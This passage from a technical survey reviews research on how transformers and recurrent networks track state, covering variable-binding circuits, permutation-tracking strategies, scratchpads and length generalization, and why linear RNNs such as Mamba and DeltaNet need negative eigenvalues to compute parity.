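Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for such long plateaus and sudden jumps. Attention weights across positions add up to one, and the training signal that would raise a position's weight is proportional to the weight it already has. Suppose attention has settled on an uninformative position whose score is 5 higher than that of the correct one. The correct position then gets a weight of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so the signal for increasing it is weak. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, Zhao and Du found that the training signal for variable names stayed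 low at first and then surged. Their theory explains how a strategy learned early can delay the learning of a better one, but it contrasts variables with punctuation and keywords, so it applies only by analogy to a network that favors the first line.

### The path from the digit to the answer

Wu and colleagues traced the answer by patching between programs with different starting digits. When the answer was not on an early line, the value generally moved along the chain of assignments. For example, in the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q, followed by a query for z, the value would move from the 8 to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the query.

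Patching individual attention heads showed which ones moved the value. One head in layer 6 handled the first link, with a smaller contribution from one in layer 7. Heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handled the second and third links, and three heads in layer 11 carried the value to the position where the network gives its answer. One of the layer-8 heads worked on both the second and third links, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each link. The evidence is weaker for the longest chains in training, because in programs with four references the patching signal disappeared after the second assignment.

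The value moves through about one link of the chain per layer, however many unrelated lines lie in between, so the network is not executing the program line by line. Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the value of every variable after each line. Probes on the best layer gave the right value for only 30.87% of the variables that had one, and the complete state for 8.90% of the lines. Most of those complete states could be easy cases, because one state in 16 comes from the end of the first line, when only one variable has a value.

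The query comes last, and each position can draw only on what precedes it. Nothing in the earlier lines shows which chain will matter, so the network must pass values along the distractor chains as well. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the network tracks only the bindings it needs therefore can't be true of those lines. More likely, each line holds the value of its own variable and the query selects one of them, so no single position ever holds the whole table of bindings.

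### The early guess stays in use

When the network learned to follow references, it kept its early guess and added a general mechanism that overrode the guess when the guess would have been wrong. In the fully trained network, when the answer was on line 1 of a program with two to four references, the first layers copied the digit straight to the final position, bypassing the chain. Patching the final position at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1, and this remained true throughout training.

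The guess from line 2 seems to have weakened during training, since the same patch worked only early in training for one group of programs. The paper describes this group in two different ways, once as programs with the answer on line 2 and once as programs without the answer on line 1.

The network used two methods, but ordinary tests did not reveal this because its accuracy was over 99.9%. The two methods became visible when Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs of 2 to 25 lines, after training it on programs of a single length. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, the network still relied on a guess suited to one program length, so accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

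### Chains longer than those in training

Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 references, although the training chains had at most four. Accuracy fell as chains got longer if the answer was on the first two lines, but otherwise stayed high at every length. They take this as evidence of a systematic method, and elsewhere suggest that the network can trace chains "to any depth".

The path traced in the patching experiments uses roughly one layer per link, but a chain of 13 references has more links than the network has layers. To follow such a chain, the network would have to handle several links in one layer, as pretrained BERT may have done in LEGO. The experiments did not examine how the network might do this.

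The answers to the longest chains may also be easier to guess. If these programs had 16 assignments, as in training, a chain of 13 leaves only three other lines. When the answer is not on the first two lines, both are outside the chain, so at most one later line can contain a competing digit. A network could then usually find the answer by looking for a digit after line 2. The experiment shows that the network generalizes beyond four references, but not that it has a procedure that works for chains of any length.

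### Swapping part of the activity

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the network stores digits and variable names separately. They took the list of 512 numbers that enters layer 6 at the right-hand side of each assignment and used a standard statistical method to re-express it as 256 components. Using simple classifiers, they found 10 components that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable name. Each group is a *subspace*, a part of the list that researchers can change without changing the rest. Swapping only the digit subspace between two programs changed the answer as expected 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name subspace did so 87.08% of the time.

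Swaps of this kind can mislead in a way that whole-list patches cannot. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a swap can act through a direction that the network does not normally use. Suppose a list holds two numbers, and later layers use only the second, which is always 0. The list is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. Copying B's whole list into A's run changes only the first number, so it does not affect the output. Copying only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally, turns A's list into (0, −1). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, although the network never used that number to tell A from B.

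Copying only the rest of the list, the component at right angles to the diagonal, gives (0, 1), which has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole list. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. In one example, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, and swapping a single learned direction moved its answer three times as far as swapping the whole list. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole list next to any subspace result.

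Most of the reported excess came from methods that select a subspace because it has a large effect on the output. Wu and colleagues selected subspaces that predict digits and names, so this criticism applies less to their work. Their high success rates are good evidence that changing these components changes the answer, but weaker evidence that the network keeps digits and names apart in exactly these components.

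### Tracking rearrangements over 100 steps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose a task in which every step matters, whereas most lines in Wu and colleagues' programs don't affect the answer. The input is a list of rearrangements of three or five objects, and the network must give the resulting order after each one. Three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120. Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for each version and used 90% of them for training. Their standard network was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

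This task contains a parity problem. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and it is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. Moving three objects in a circle takes two swaps, so it is even. The final order is odd if the sequence contained an odd number of odd rearrangements. Knowing the parity only halves the number of possible orders, from 6 to 3 for three objects or from 120 to 60 for five.

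Li and colleagues considered four procedures and worked out what each would look like in a network's internal activity. Their patching tests used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They copied the activity at all positions up to some step t from one sequence to the other. If this restores the original answer, those positions contain some of the information about the first rearrangement that the network still needs. If it has no effect, that information has already moved to later positions.

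| Procedure | What a probe should find | Shortest opening stretch that still affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Layer 5 has the order after 5 steps, layer 6 after 6 | Grows by one step per layer |
| All steps at once | The order at every length, from a fixed layer on | Any stretch matters before that layer, and only the whole sequence matters after it |
| In pairs | The length solved doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
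| Parity first, then pairs | Parity at every length from an early layer on, and the full order at lengths that double | Doubles with each layer, but restores only about half the effect until it covers the whole sequence |

The "half" in the last row averages two kinds of sequence pair. When the two sequences lead to orders of the same parity, the parity needs no correction and the pattern is the same as for pairing. When the parities differ, a partial patch leaves the parity wrong because the network has already collected it from the whole sequence.

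### Two solutions to the same task

The trained networks matched either the pairing pattern or the pattern for computing parity first. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the networks updated step by step or computed everything at once. This held even with three objects, where a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compute everything at once for inputs of any length. Two runs of the same network sometimes ended up with different solutions when only the order of the training examples differed.

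Several independent measurements identified the same solution in a given network. In the parity-first networks, probes detected parity in early layers. With three objects, a probe at around layer 2 gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3, as expected if the network had computed only the parity by then. In the pairing networks, parity was linearly readable only in the last layer or not at all.

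Li and colleagues also found differences in attention when they measured how consistently each head gave more weight to odd rearrangements than to even ones. With three objects, the two highest-scoring heads in a parity-first network did so at 90% and 86% of sequence lengths, while no head in a pairing network exceeded about 3%. Parity-first networks thus contain heads suited to counting odd rearrangements, much as the transformers in earlier experiments seemed to count ones. In the pairing networks, attention formed a rough tree, reaching over wider stretches of the sequence in each successive layer.

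Parity-first networks learned the parity for all 100 positions before they began to get the full order right at greater lengths. Pairing networks improved on parity and full order together, usually learned faster and reached a lower loss.

These networks probably learned parity because training supplied the correct order after every step. He and colleagues found support for this in small transformers that tracked five objects without writing out any steps. Some runs, all trained with the intermediate answers, reached an accuracy of about 1/60, which is the rate expected from getting the parity right and guessing among the 60 orders that share it. The others stayed near 1/120, the rate expected from pure guessing.

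### Length and preliminary training

Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. For pairing networks, this length was the same for the parity and the full order. Parity-first networks still got the parity right on sequences that were too long for them to order correctly. Pairing networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-first networks did.

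The difference appeared early in training. In one experiment, Li and colleagues increased the training length in stages. After training on the first 25 steps, all the networks handled that length, but only those that went on to learn pairing, rather than parity first, could already manage 50 steps.

A network's size had little influence on which solution it learned. Its type and starting weights mattered much more. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two solutions, whether or not they had already been trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the pairing solution if they had already been trained on text and the parity-first solution if they had not.

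Li and colleagues could also steer which solution a network learned. When they first trained a network to predict only whether each order was odd or even, it went on to learn the parity-first solution. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn pairing. Other networks were first trained to predict the next item in sequences generated from four "topics", each of which made certain rearrangements more likely. These networks always learned pairing afterwards. Training networks to predict the next item in completely random sequences made no difference.

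Training on parity, a correct part of the task, led networks to the solution that usually generalized less well. Similarly, in LEGO, training on the last variable interfered with learning the variables in between. Low loss on a useful subtask is therefore a poor predictor of which full solution a network will learn.

### More than one correct procedure

Neither kind of network updated a state from left to right, yet both were accurate near the training length. Pairing is also exact, but a layer stores the combined effect of a stretch of the input rather than the current order. A researcher who looked only for a running state would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network relied on chance regularities.

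It makes more sense to ask which correct procedure a network's layers can carry out and how completely the network has learned that procedure. Even the pairing networks, which had the structure of a general procedure, fell short by this standard. They failed on sequences only a little longer than those they had trained on, although they had enough layers to handle much longer ones.

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient", because a network that used the pairing procedure would have to show the pattern, but a network that shows the pattern might be doing something more complicated. They are confident in ruling out procedures whose patterns did not appear, but less sure how the parity-first networks combine the remaining information. The method these networks use seems brittle and may partly rely on memorized cases.

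### Partial states that last

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that some transformers never get past the first stage. They trained small networks from random weights, most of them with four layers, on sequences of 100 updates. One run with four objects lasted five million training updates. The network learned the exact order only for the first nine steps. From step 17 on, it still got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but in those cases it chose the correct order only 8.28% of the time. Twelve orders share each parity, so guessing among them would give 8.33%.

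Beyond the short initial stretch, shuffling the earlier rearrangements barely changed these networks' predictions. Zhang and Li proved that a network that ignores the order of three or more rearrangements of four objects can work out only parity with certainty. A network with low accuracy on the whole task may therefore be computing parity almost perfectly.

Zhang and Li also found partial states in recurrent networks and showed that the networks used them. At one stage of learning to track even rearrangements of five objects, the networks represented where two of the objects were but not how the other three were arranged. Zhang and Li copied the part of the stored state that lay along a few directions (three in four of the networks, seven in the other two) from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the sequence that the copied part came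 from. They also made the two comparisons needed to guard against a misleading subspace swap. Copying the whole layer's state gave almost the same result, and copying everything except those directions mostly left the predictions unchanged.

### From small networks to pretrained language models

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary text. Tang and colleagues looked for intermediate states in the boxes task. If a model applied the operations one after another across its layers, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. They found no such order in CodeLlama-13B, which seemed to combine the operations in parallel. They suspect that this is because the text names every object that moves, so the model can retrieve names without updating a state. A list of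 rearrangements never contains the answer, so a model cannot copy it from the text.

For plain chains of assignments, *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) reports a mechanism closer to the one in Wu and colleagues' network. Thirteen pretrained models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines when they had to answer immediately. The researchers then added a trainable adjustment to one layer of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, and left the original weights unchanged. The adjustment had 65,537 parameters, under 0.01% of the model's size, and raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

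Probes suggested that in the original model, the first four lines of a chain carried information about which chain they belonged to. With the adjustment, this information appeared to spread through the middle layers until it covered all 16 lines of the test programs. Like Wu and colleagues' network, the adjusted model passed information from line to line, but it passed the chain's identity, and the value stayed in place until the query retrieved it in a late layer.

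To check that the model used this relay, Jin and colleagues stopped each line from attending to the line that defined its variable. The model had two chains to choose between, and its accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines fell to between 48% and 55%. When they blocked the same connections after the relay had finished, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

The adjustment can't move information between positions, so the model's original attention heads must do that. Jin and colleagues also made the same kind of adjustment to copies of another model, OLMo, saved at different points in its original training. Without the adjustment, both copies followed fewer than two lines. With it, the copy saved after 84 billion tokens followed about 10, and the one saved after 336 billion followed about 24. The later copy had acquired much more of the mechanism for following references, but this wasn't visible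 in its unaided answers.

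## What changes when the model writes out its steps

A transformer with a scratchpad runs a new forward pass for every token it writes, so a 12-layer transformer that writes 40 running parities goes through its layers 40 times instead of once. The written text also stores the state, but the model still has to find the right piece of the input at each step, and on long inputs it often picks the wrong one.

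### Two written traces

In the parity format of Anil and colleagues, the model receives the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 and writes 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, the parity after each bit. To write the fifth entry, it needs only the fourth entry (1) and the fifth bit (1), which combine to 0. Every later step applies the same update to two inputs, so its sensitivity stays bounded however long the string is.

With a comment after each line, the program a = True; b = not a; a = b; c = not a becomes:

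```
a = True
# a is True
b = not a
# b is False
a = b
# a is False
c = not a
# c is True
```

The last comment depends on the latest value of a, which is False, but an earlier comment gives its old value, True. The current state in the parity scratchpad is always the last token, while the state in a program trace is spread over the most recent comments on each variable, some of them many lines back. A step in a program trace can therefore also fail by using an outdated value.

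Zhou and colleagues describe a scratchpad as a way to unroll a loop. Their programming language, RASP-L, has no loops, but a model generates text in a loop, and the text can hold the state between passes. The model can therefore solve an n-step problem one step at a time.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of this simplification. The *globality degree* of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that a network must combine, besides counting how often each token occurs, to do detectably better than chance. For the parity of k hidden positions, where k is at most half the string, the degree is k, because any k − 1 of those bits give no information about the answer. Writing out the running parity of the hidden positions lowers the degree to 2. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently get beyond chance only if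 the degree stays constant as inputs grow. The measure can't explain why full parity is hard, since the number of ones already determines the answer.

### Fine-tuning on scratchpads did not extend the range

In 2022, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models to write these scratchpads. On both parity and variable assignment, the models were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, much like the models that answered directly. Padding the text helped only partly, so the researchers looked at where in the scratchpad the errors began.

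When a string was longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even at early steps that they handled well in shorter strings. The fifth running parity, for example, depends only on the first five bits, so the update itself is no harder in a 40-bit string than in a 20-bit one. The longer string just has more irrelevant text around the relevant part. Anil and colleagues concluded that attention was not picking out the right part of the input.

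To test this, researchers trained four models on parity, varying which parts of the text each had access to. Suppose the string is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0 in its scratchpad so far. The next step needs only the last 0 and the fourth bit of the string. One model had access to everything. For the others, the researchers replaced the irrelevant scratchpad entries, the irrelevant input bits, or both with dummy tokens. The model with both replaced generalized perfectly to longer strings. Irrelevant input bits did more harm than irrelevant scratchpad entries.

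The experiment shows that the models could reliably combine two bits, and that errors in finding those bits were enough to make the result wrong. It is not a remedy, because hiding every bit except one gives the network the location it would otherwise have to find.

### From short examples to 20 coin flips

Prompting gave a better result than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues left the weights of a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model unchanged and put a few short, solved coin-flip stories into its input, followed by new problems with up to 20 turns. In one case, the model wrote a correct 20-turn solution from examples with three turns. Anil and colleagues describe the accuracy at 20 turns as "highly nontrivial" and call the ability "variable length template matching", meaning that the model copies the form of the solution from the examples and repeats it as often as the new problem requires.

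The wording of the stories may have helped. Each turn has a number and a name, and the solution repeats both. For example, "(4) Then Williams flips" becomes "(4) After Williams flips, coin turns to tails." A model that has just written "(3)" can find the matching turn by searching the question for the same number. A plain string of bits has no such labels, so the model has to find the matching bit by position alone.

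The model also follows whatever procedure the examples contain. Jason Wei and colleagues had earlier used coin-flip examples whose solutions add up the flips and check whether the total is even, according to Anil and colleagues. Those examples show the model how to count flips, not how to keep track of the coin's state after each flip, and Wei and colleagues tested them only on problems with up to four flips.

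Anil and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with prompting by training the model on problems that each came with solved examples. On coin flips, this beat prompting alone at all lengths, including those beyond the training range. Fine-tuning without the examples improved accuracy on short problems but reduced it on long ones. On variable assignment, the solved examples made little difference, and both fine-tuned models failed on longer programs.

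Anil and colleagues suggest that the model could already extend coin-flip solutions before fine-tuning, so training only had to make each step more reliable. The model could not already do this for programs, so fine-tuning had to teach it a new skill, which it learned only for the training lengths. To check this explanation, they rewrote the coin-flip task in an artificial style that the original model handled badly, and fine-tuning with examples then failed on long coin-flip problems too. This supports their explanation because the underlying task was the same, but it is a single check, and they left a more rigorous test to later work. Programs also require the model to find the latest value of each variable, which could be a separate reason for the difference.

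### Easy to learn but hard to extend

Some researchers report that a scratchpad makes parity easy, and others report that transformers with scratchpads fail at it, but these results are compatible because they concern different lengths. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers easily learn parity when training includes the running parities, and Hahn and Rofin found flat minima for this version of the task, which is consistent with that result. Both studied whether a network can learn the task at a given length. Anil and colleagues' models could also do this, and failed only on strings longer than those in training.

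Abbe and colleagues showed that a network can learn every written step and still fail when a problem needs more steps than it saw in training. Their task resembles following a chain of variable references. The input lists 24 one-way links between 24 points, which form either one ring or two, and the network must decide whether two marked points are in the same ring. The scratchpad starts at one marked point and follows the links until it reaches the other or returns to the start. Every training example needed 6 steps and every test example needed 12, though both had 24 links. The network soon reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the test examples.

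The input was no longer than before, so unfamiliar input positions can't explain the failure. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a procedure that depended on the number of steps. Their training set strongly favored this, since stopping after six steps was always right. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect on a counting task, where networks did not generalize at all if every training sequence had the same length. Varying the lengths removes this shortcut, but Anil and colleagues' models failed even with varied training lengths.

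### Making the right token easier to find

Several later formats extend the range by making it easier to find the next relevant token. Their starting point can be the same five-bit string:

| Format | Input | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Index labels | a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 | + c − d + |
| Position coupling | 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0, with position numbers that match the input's |

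Zhou and colleagues added the index labels. Their scratchpad uses + for even and − for odd, and lists only the labels of the ones. For example, if the first two ones are at c and d, the scratchpad starts with +, changes to − at c, and returns to + at d. The network no longer has to count to find the next position, because it can search for the label it has just written and move on from there. They also packed several examples into each training text and shifted them at random, so that training covered all the position numbers.

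Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks from random weights for each maximum training length and tested them on strings of 50 bits. Some of the networks trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, as were all of those trained on strings of up to 40. They believed this to be the first strong length generalization on parity by transformers trained from scratch. But 50 bits is only a quarter more than 40, so the result is far from showing that the networks learned a procedure that works at any length.

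Some scratchpads make a task harder. Networks generalized well at finding the most common item in a list without any written steps. Zhou and colleagues then trained them with a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but needs a more complicated RASP-L program than the task itself. Training took much longer, and accuracy on the final answer fell. Writing out steps helps when each step is simpler than the original problem, and it helps a lot with parity.

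Abbe and colleagues instead limited the network's input at each step. In their *inductive scratchpad*, a separator marks the end of each state, and the network produces the next state from only the question and the latest state. They hide the earlier states and renumber the positions, so the twelfth step looks like the second. With this format, the network that had failed on rings could handle 12 steps after training on 6.

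The parity experiments also used random gaps between the bits and based the written states on the bits' positions. Networks trained on up to 30 bits then handled 50 to 55, depending on the random starting point. The paper's best-known figure, generalization to six times the training length, comes from addition. With one format, networks trained on numbers of up to 4 digits could add numbers of 26 digits, but this format required a less natural way of writing the input. With a format closer to ordinary addition, networks went from 10 digits in training to 18.

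In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why such formats work. They prove that an idealized form of attention generalizes to longer inputs under two main conditions. Each new token must depend on a small number of earlier tokens that does not grow with the input, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another. A parity scratchpad meets the first condition but not the second, because the distance between a bit and its scratchpad entry grows with the string. Position coupling fixes this by giving corresponding tokens the same position number, so that the seventh bit and the seventh running parity are neighbors for attention at any length.

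To test the first condition separately, Golowich and colleagues had networks write only every kth running parity, with k set to 2, 3 or 4. With k = 2, the string 0 0 1 1 0 1 gives 0 0 1. Each entry depends on k + 1 earlier tokens. All the versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but on longer strings the networks did better the smaller k was. A smaller k means a longer scratchpad with more places to make a mistake, and an answer counted as correct only if every token was right, so making the steps simpler helped more than adding steps hurt.

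Another experiment left out the written steps and used special markers in the input to show which bits counted. Networks trained on inputs of 20 to 50 tokens, with at most eight marked bits, were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens. With more marked bits than in training, accuracy fell quickly even at familiar lengths. The networks had learned to ignore far more irrelevant text than they saw in training, but not to combine more bits. A scratchpad helps with combining more bits because each step combines only two.

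In variable assignment, nobody can assign matching position numbers in advance, because the line to read next depends on the program. Golowich and colleagues point out that giving the network the right number would do part of the computation for it. They therefore trained the network to predict both the next token and its position number. The task was to follow a chain of two to five assignments from a given variable. The networks generalized well to inputs up to three times as long as those in training, and did much worse without the position coupling or without the scratchpad. Because the longer inputs added assignments to search through without lengthening the chains, the result is good evidence that the networks can search longer inputs but weak evidence that they can execute more steps.

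### What training can provably find

These experiments leave open whether ordinary training reliably finds a procedure that generalizes. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that it does in a simplified setting. They studied a one-layer transformer without position information on the LEGO task, in which each line, such as b = −a, sets a variable by applying an action to the previous variable's value. The network reads all the lines, then writes each variable's value in turn.

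To write the next value, the network has to retrieve the latest value and the line with the action to apply to it, then apply that action. It learned retrieval and application separately during training. It could learn to apply the actions from single-step chains, because they contain nothing irrelevant. Its attention then learned from two-step chains which line to retrieve.

How far this generalizes depends on the kind of action. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as in adding a number on a clock face, training on one and two steps is enough for much longer chains. The proof covers chains up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. If the actions are arbitrary rearrangements of the values, it covers only chains longer than the training chains by a constant factor.

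The difference comes from how sharply the network learns to focus its attention. Of the 120 rearrangements of five values, 24 take the first value to the second. A network can therefore put some of its attention on the wrong line and still write the right value, so training does little to correct this. The fault appears only in longer texts. If each irrelevant line gets 1/200 of the attention that the relevant lines get together, two such lines have almost no effect, but 200 of them take half the attention.

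Huang and colleagues got past this limit by having the network write its own training examples. A network that has learned chains of a certain length can solve chains twice as long, and those solutions become the training examples for the next round. The researchers proved that each round doubles the length, until the chains use up all the available variable names. In their experiments, a few rounds brought the network's accuracy on rearrangements up to its accuracy on the easier actions. By writing out its steps, a single-layer transformer can learn to track rearrangements of five values, a task that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve for every length in one forward pass.

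The theorem does not quite cover parity, because it requires the number of values to grow slowly with the vocabulary and parity has only two. With two values, half of all lines contain the right action by chance, so a model that attends to the wrong line would often still get the right answer. The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it supplies the correct earlier values at every step, so mistakes do not build up.

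*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* concerns the parity of k hidden positions among n, where k is a fixed share of n. If training provides only the final answers, no method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients can do better than chance with a reasonable number of examples and steps. If training also provides intermediate results, a network can learn the task quickly and then learn to do it without them.

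The written steps combine parities in pairs, forming a tree, rather than keeping a running parity. For 16 hidden positions, the tree has eight parities of two bits, four of four bits, two of eight bits, and the answer. The researchers blanked out one level at a time, starting with the eight two-bit parities. After each change, the error jumped, then soon returned to nearly zero as another layer of the model began doing the missing calculations.

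The network had a lot of help. The researchers assigned each level of the tree to a layer in advance, restricted attention to match, and rounded the weights to whole numbers so that later training would not disturb earlier layers. They also kept the input length fixed. The proof therefore shows that training can find the hidden positions and move the steps inside the network, but not that an ordinary transformer would learn the tree or apply it to longer strings.

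### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A network could in principle write correct steps but compute the answer directly from the input, without using them. Changing a step while the network is writing can test for this. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, for which the correct scratchpad is 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, and an experimenter changes the fourth entry from 1 to 0 as soon as the network writes it. A network that relies on its scratchpad will continue with 1 1 0 1 and give the wrong answer, 1, while one that works from the input will return to 0 0 1 0 and answer 0.

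Some of the experiments limit what the network can use, which makes it very likely that the network depends on the written steps. When Anil and colleagues hid everything except the last running parity and the next bit, the network could get information about the earlier bits only from that parity. In Huang and colleagues' one-layer network, nearly all the attention goes to the latest written value and the next action, so a wrong value would lead to a wrong continuation. The inductive scratchpad leaves the whole question visible, but the network can determine which step comes next only from the latest state.

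The network that needed written steps to learn the task could later answer without them because it had enough layers to combine 16 bits in pairs. Another network with spare layers might also compute the answer without using its steps, even if it still writes them out, so correct steps next to a correct answer are weak evidence that the steps produced it. The evidence is stronger on inputs that are too long for the network to solve in one forward pass, such as those on which Golowich and colleagues' networks did much worse without a scratchpad.

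### Execution and discovery

Training on running parities shows the network how to solve the problem. The examples break the task into steps and give the correct value to store after each one. The network still has to learn a two-bit update and a way to find the next bit, but it does not have to discover that a running parity is useful. Success on longer strings shows that it can execute the procedure for more steps than it has practiced, which memorizing whole strings would not allow. This success does not show that the network could find the procedure on its own.

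The formats that generalize best also supply more of the solution. Index labels indicate the network's place in the string, position coupling indicates which tokens belong together, and the inductive scratchpad indicates which text to ignore. Each uses something the researchers already knew about the correct algorithm. This knowledge is easy to get for parity and simple programs, but there would be no obvious way to choose the labels or decide what counts as the state for a task whose correct procedure nobody can write down.

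Abbe and colleagues studied networks that have a scratchpad but no examples of what to write in it, so the only training signal comes from the final answer. For a version of the ring task, they proved that a transformer starting from random weights still can't get beyond chance with a reasonable amount of training. They conjecture that the same holds for every task with a growing globality degree. The extra space is not enough because the final answer gives almost no information about which first step would have been useful. The proof does not cover models already trained on ordinary text, which contains many worked solutions. Such a model may start out with useful steps to try, as the coin-flip experiments suggest.

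A network's failure on long strings is more informative when its training examples include the intermediate steps. A network trained only on final answers may fail because it found a shortcut that fits the training data as well as the intended algorithm does. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples that included the running parities, so a lack of information about the algorithm can't explain the errors. The models had learned to update the parity but not to find the next bit in a longer string, which the algorithm also requires.

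## How architecture affects state tracking

A recurrent network can carry out the intended algorithm for parity by storing one bit and flipping it at each 1. This explains why LSTMs stayed accurate on parity in experiments where transformers failed.

Not every recurrent network can track parity. Many newer ones use a simpler update that makes training faster, and their success on parity can depend on the sign of a single number in that update.

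### Linear updates

An LSTM applies a non-linear function to its state at every step, so the hardware has to process the tokens in order. A *linear* recurrent network updates its state using only multiplication and addition:

h(t) = a · h(t−1) + b.

Here h is the state, and the network computes the multiplier a and the added number b from the current input. Two successive updates combine into one of the same form. Applying a₁ and b₁, then a₂ and b₂, gives a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂). The hardware can therefore combine updates in pairs before computing the state, as in the earlier example with "double x" and "add 1". Mamba and DeltaNet, two alternatives to the transformer, work this way.

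In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) describe two ways for such a network to compute parity. One is to count the ones by setting a = 1 and adding each bit to the state. But the count grows with the string until it no longer fits in the available precision, and the rest of the network still has to determine whether the count is odd or even. A transformer that counts ones has the same problem.

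The other way uses a negative multiplier. For each 1, the network sets a = −1 and b = 1, and for each 0, a = 1 and b = 0. The state starts at 0. On the string 1 0 1 1 0, it becomes 1, stays at 1, returns to 0 (because −1 + 1 = 0), becomes 1 again and stays there. The state is always 0 or 1 and equals the parity of the bits read so far.

### Why the multiplier has to be negative

On a string of ones, the network applies the same update at every step, while the parity alternates. Each change in the state is a times the previous change:

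h(t+1) − h(t) = a · (h(t) − h(t−1)).

If a is −1, the state goes back and forth, but if a is positive, it keeps moving in one direction. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the state is 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it approaches 2. The states after 20 and 21 ones differ by about a millionth. Eventually the difference is too small for the computer to store, and the network gives the same answer for odd and even counts. If a is 1 or more, the state can grow until it exceeds the largest number the computer can hold.

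In a real network the state contains many numbers, and the multiplier is a matrix. Along certain directions, a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses the state, by a factor called an *eigenvalue*. Some matrices also rotate the state, and these have complex eigenvalues. Yash Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that networks like Mamba, which multiply each stored number separately, cannot compute parity at every length if all their multipliers are positive. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to networks like DeltaNet, whose matrices mix the stored numbers, and showed that at least one layer needs a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. The original designs of Mamba and DeltaNet keep every eigenvalue between 0 and 1.

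Grazzi and colleagues fixed this by extending the range of the multipliers from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. Mamba computes each multiplier as a number s between 0 and 1, which they replaced with 2s − 1. DeltaNet multiplies its state by 1 − β along one chosen direction, where β is between 0 and 1, and they changed this factor to 1 − 2β. Neither change requires more computation. The multipliers still never exceed 1 in absolute value, so the state remains stable over long inputs.

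They trained the networks on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. Each figure in this table is the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is the accuracy expected from guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

| Network | Range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM (non-linear recurrent network) | – | 1.000 | 0.787 |
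| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

In the modular arithmetic task, the network computes the value of an expression without brackets, such as a sum, in a number system that wraps around. Repeatedly multiplying by a negative number alternates the sign, which is enough for parity but not for counting in threes. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting in threes requires a rotation. Two successive reflections make a rotation, so DeltaNet can build one from several updates, but Mamba can't because it updates each stored number separately.

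DeltaNet's reflections can also swap two variables. Suppose the state holds x = 4 and y = 2. A reflection can keep their average, 3, and reverse their difference, which gives x = 2 and y = 4. In a test with five objects that allowed only swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer version with the original range handled sequences only slightly longer than those in training.

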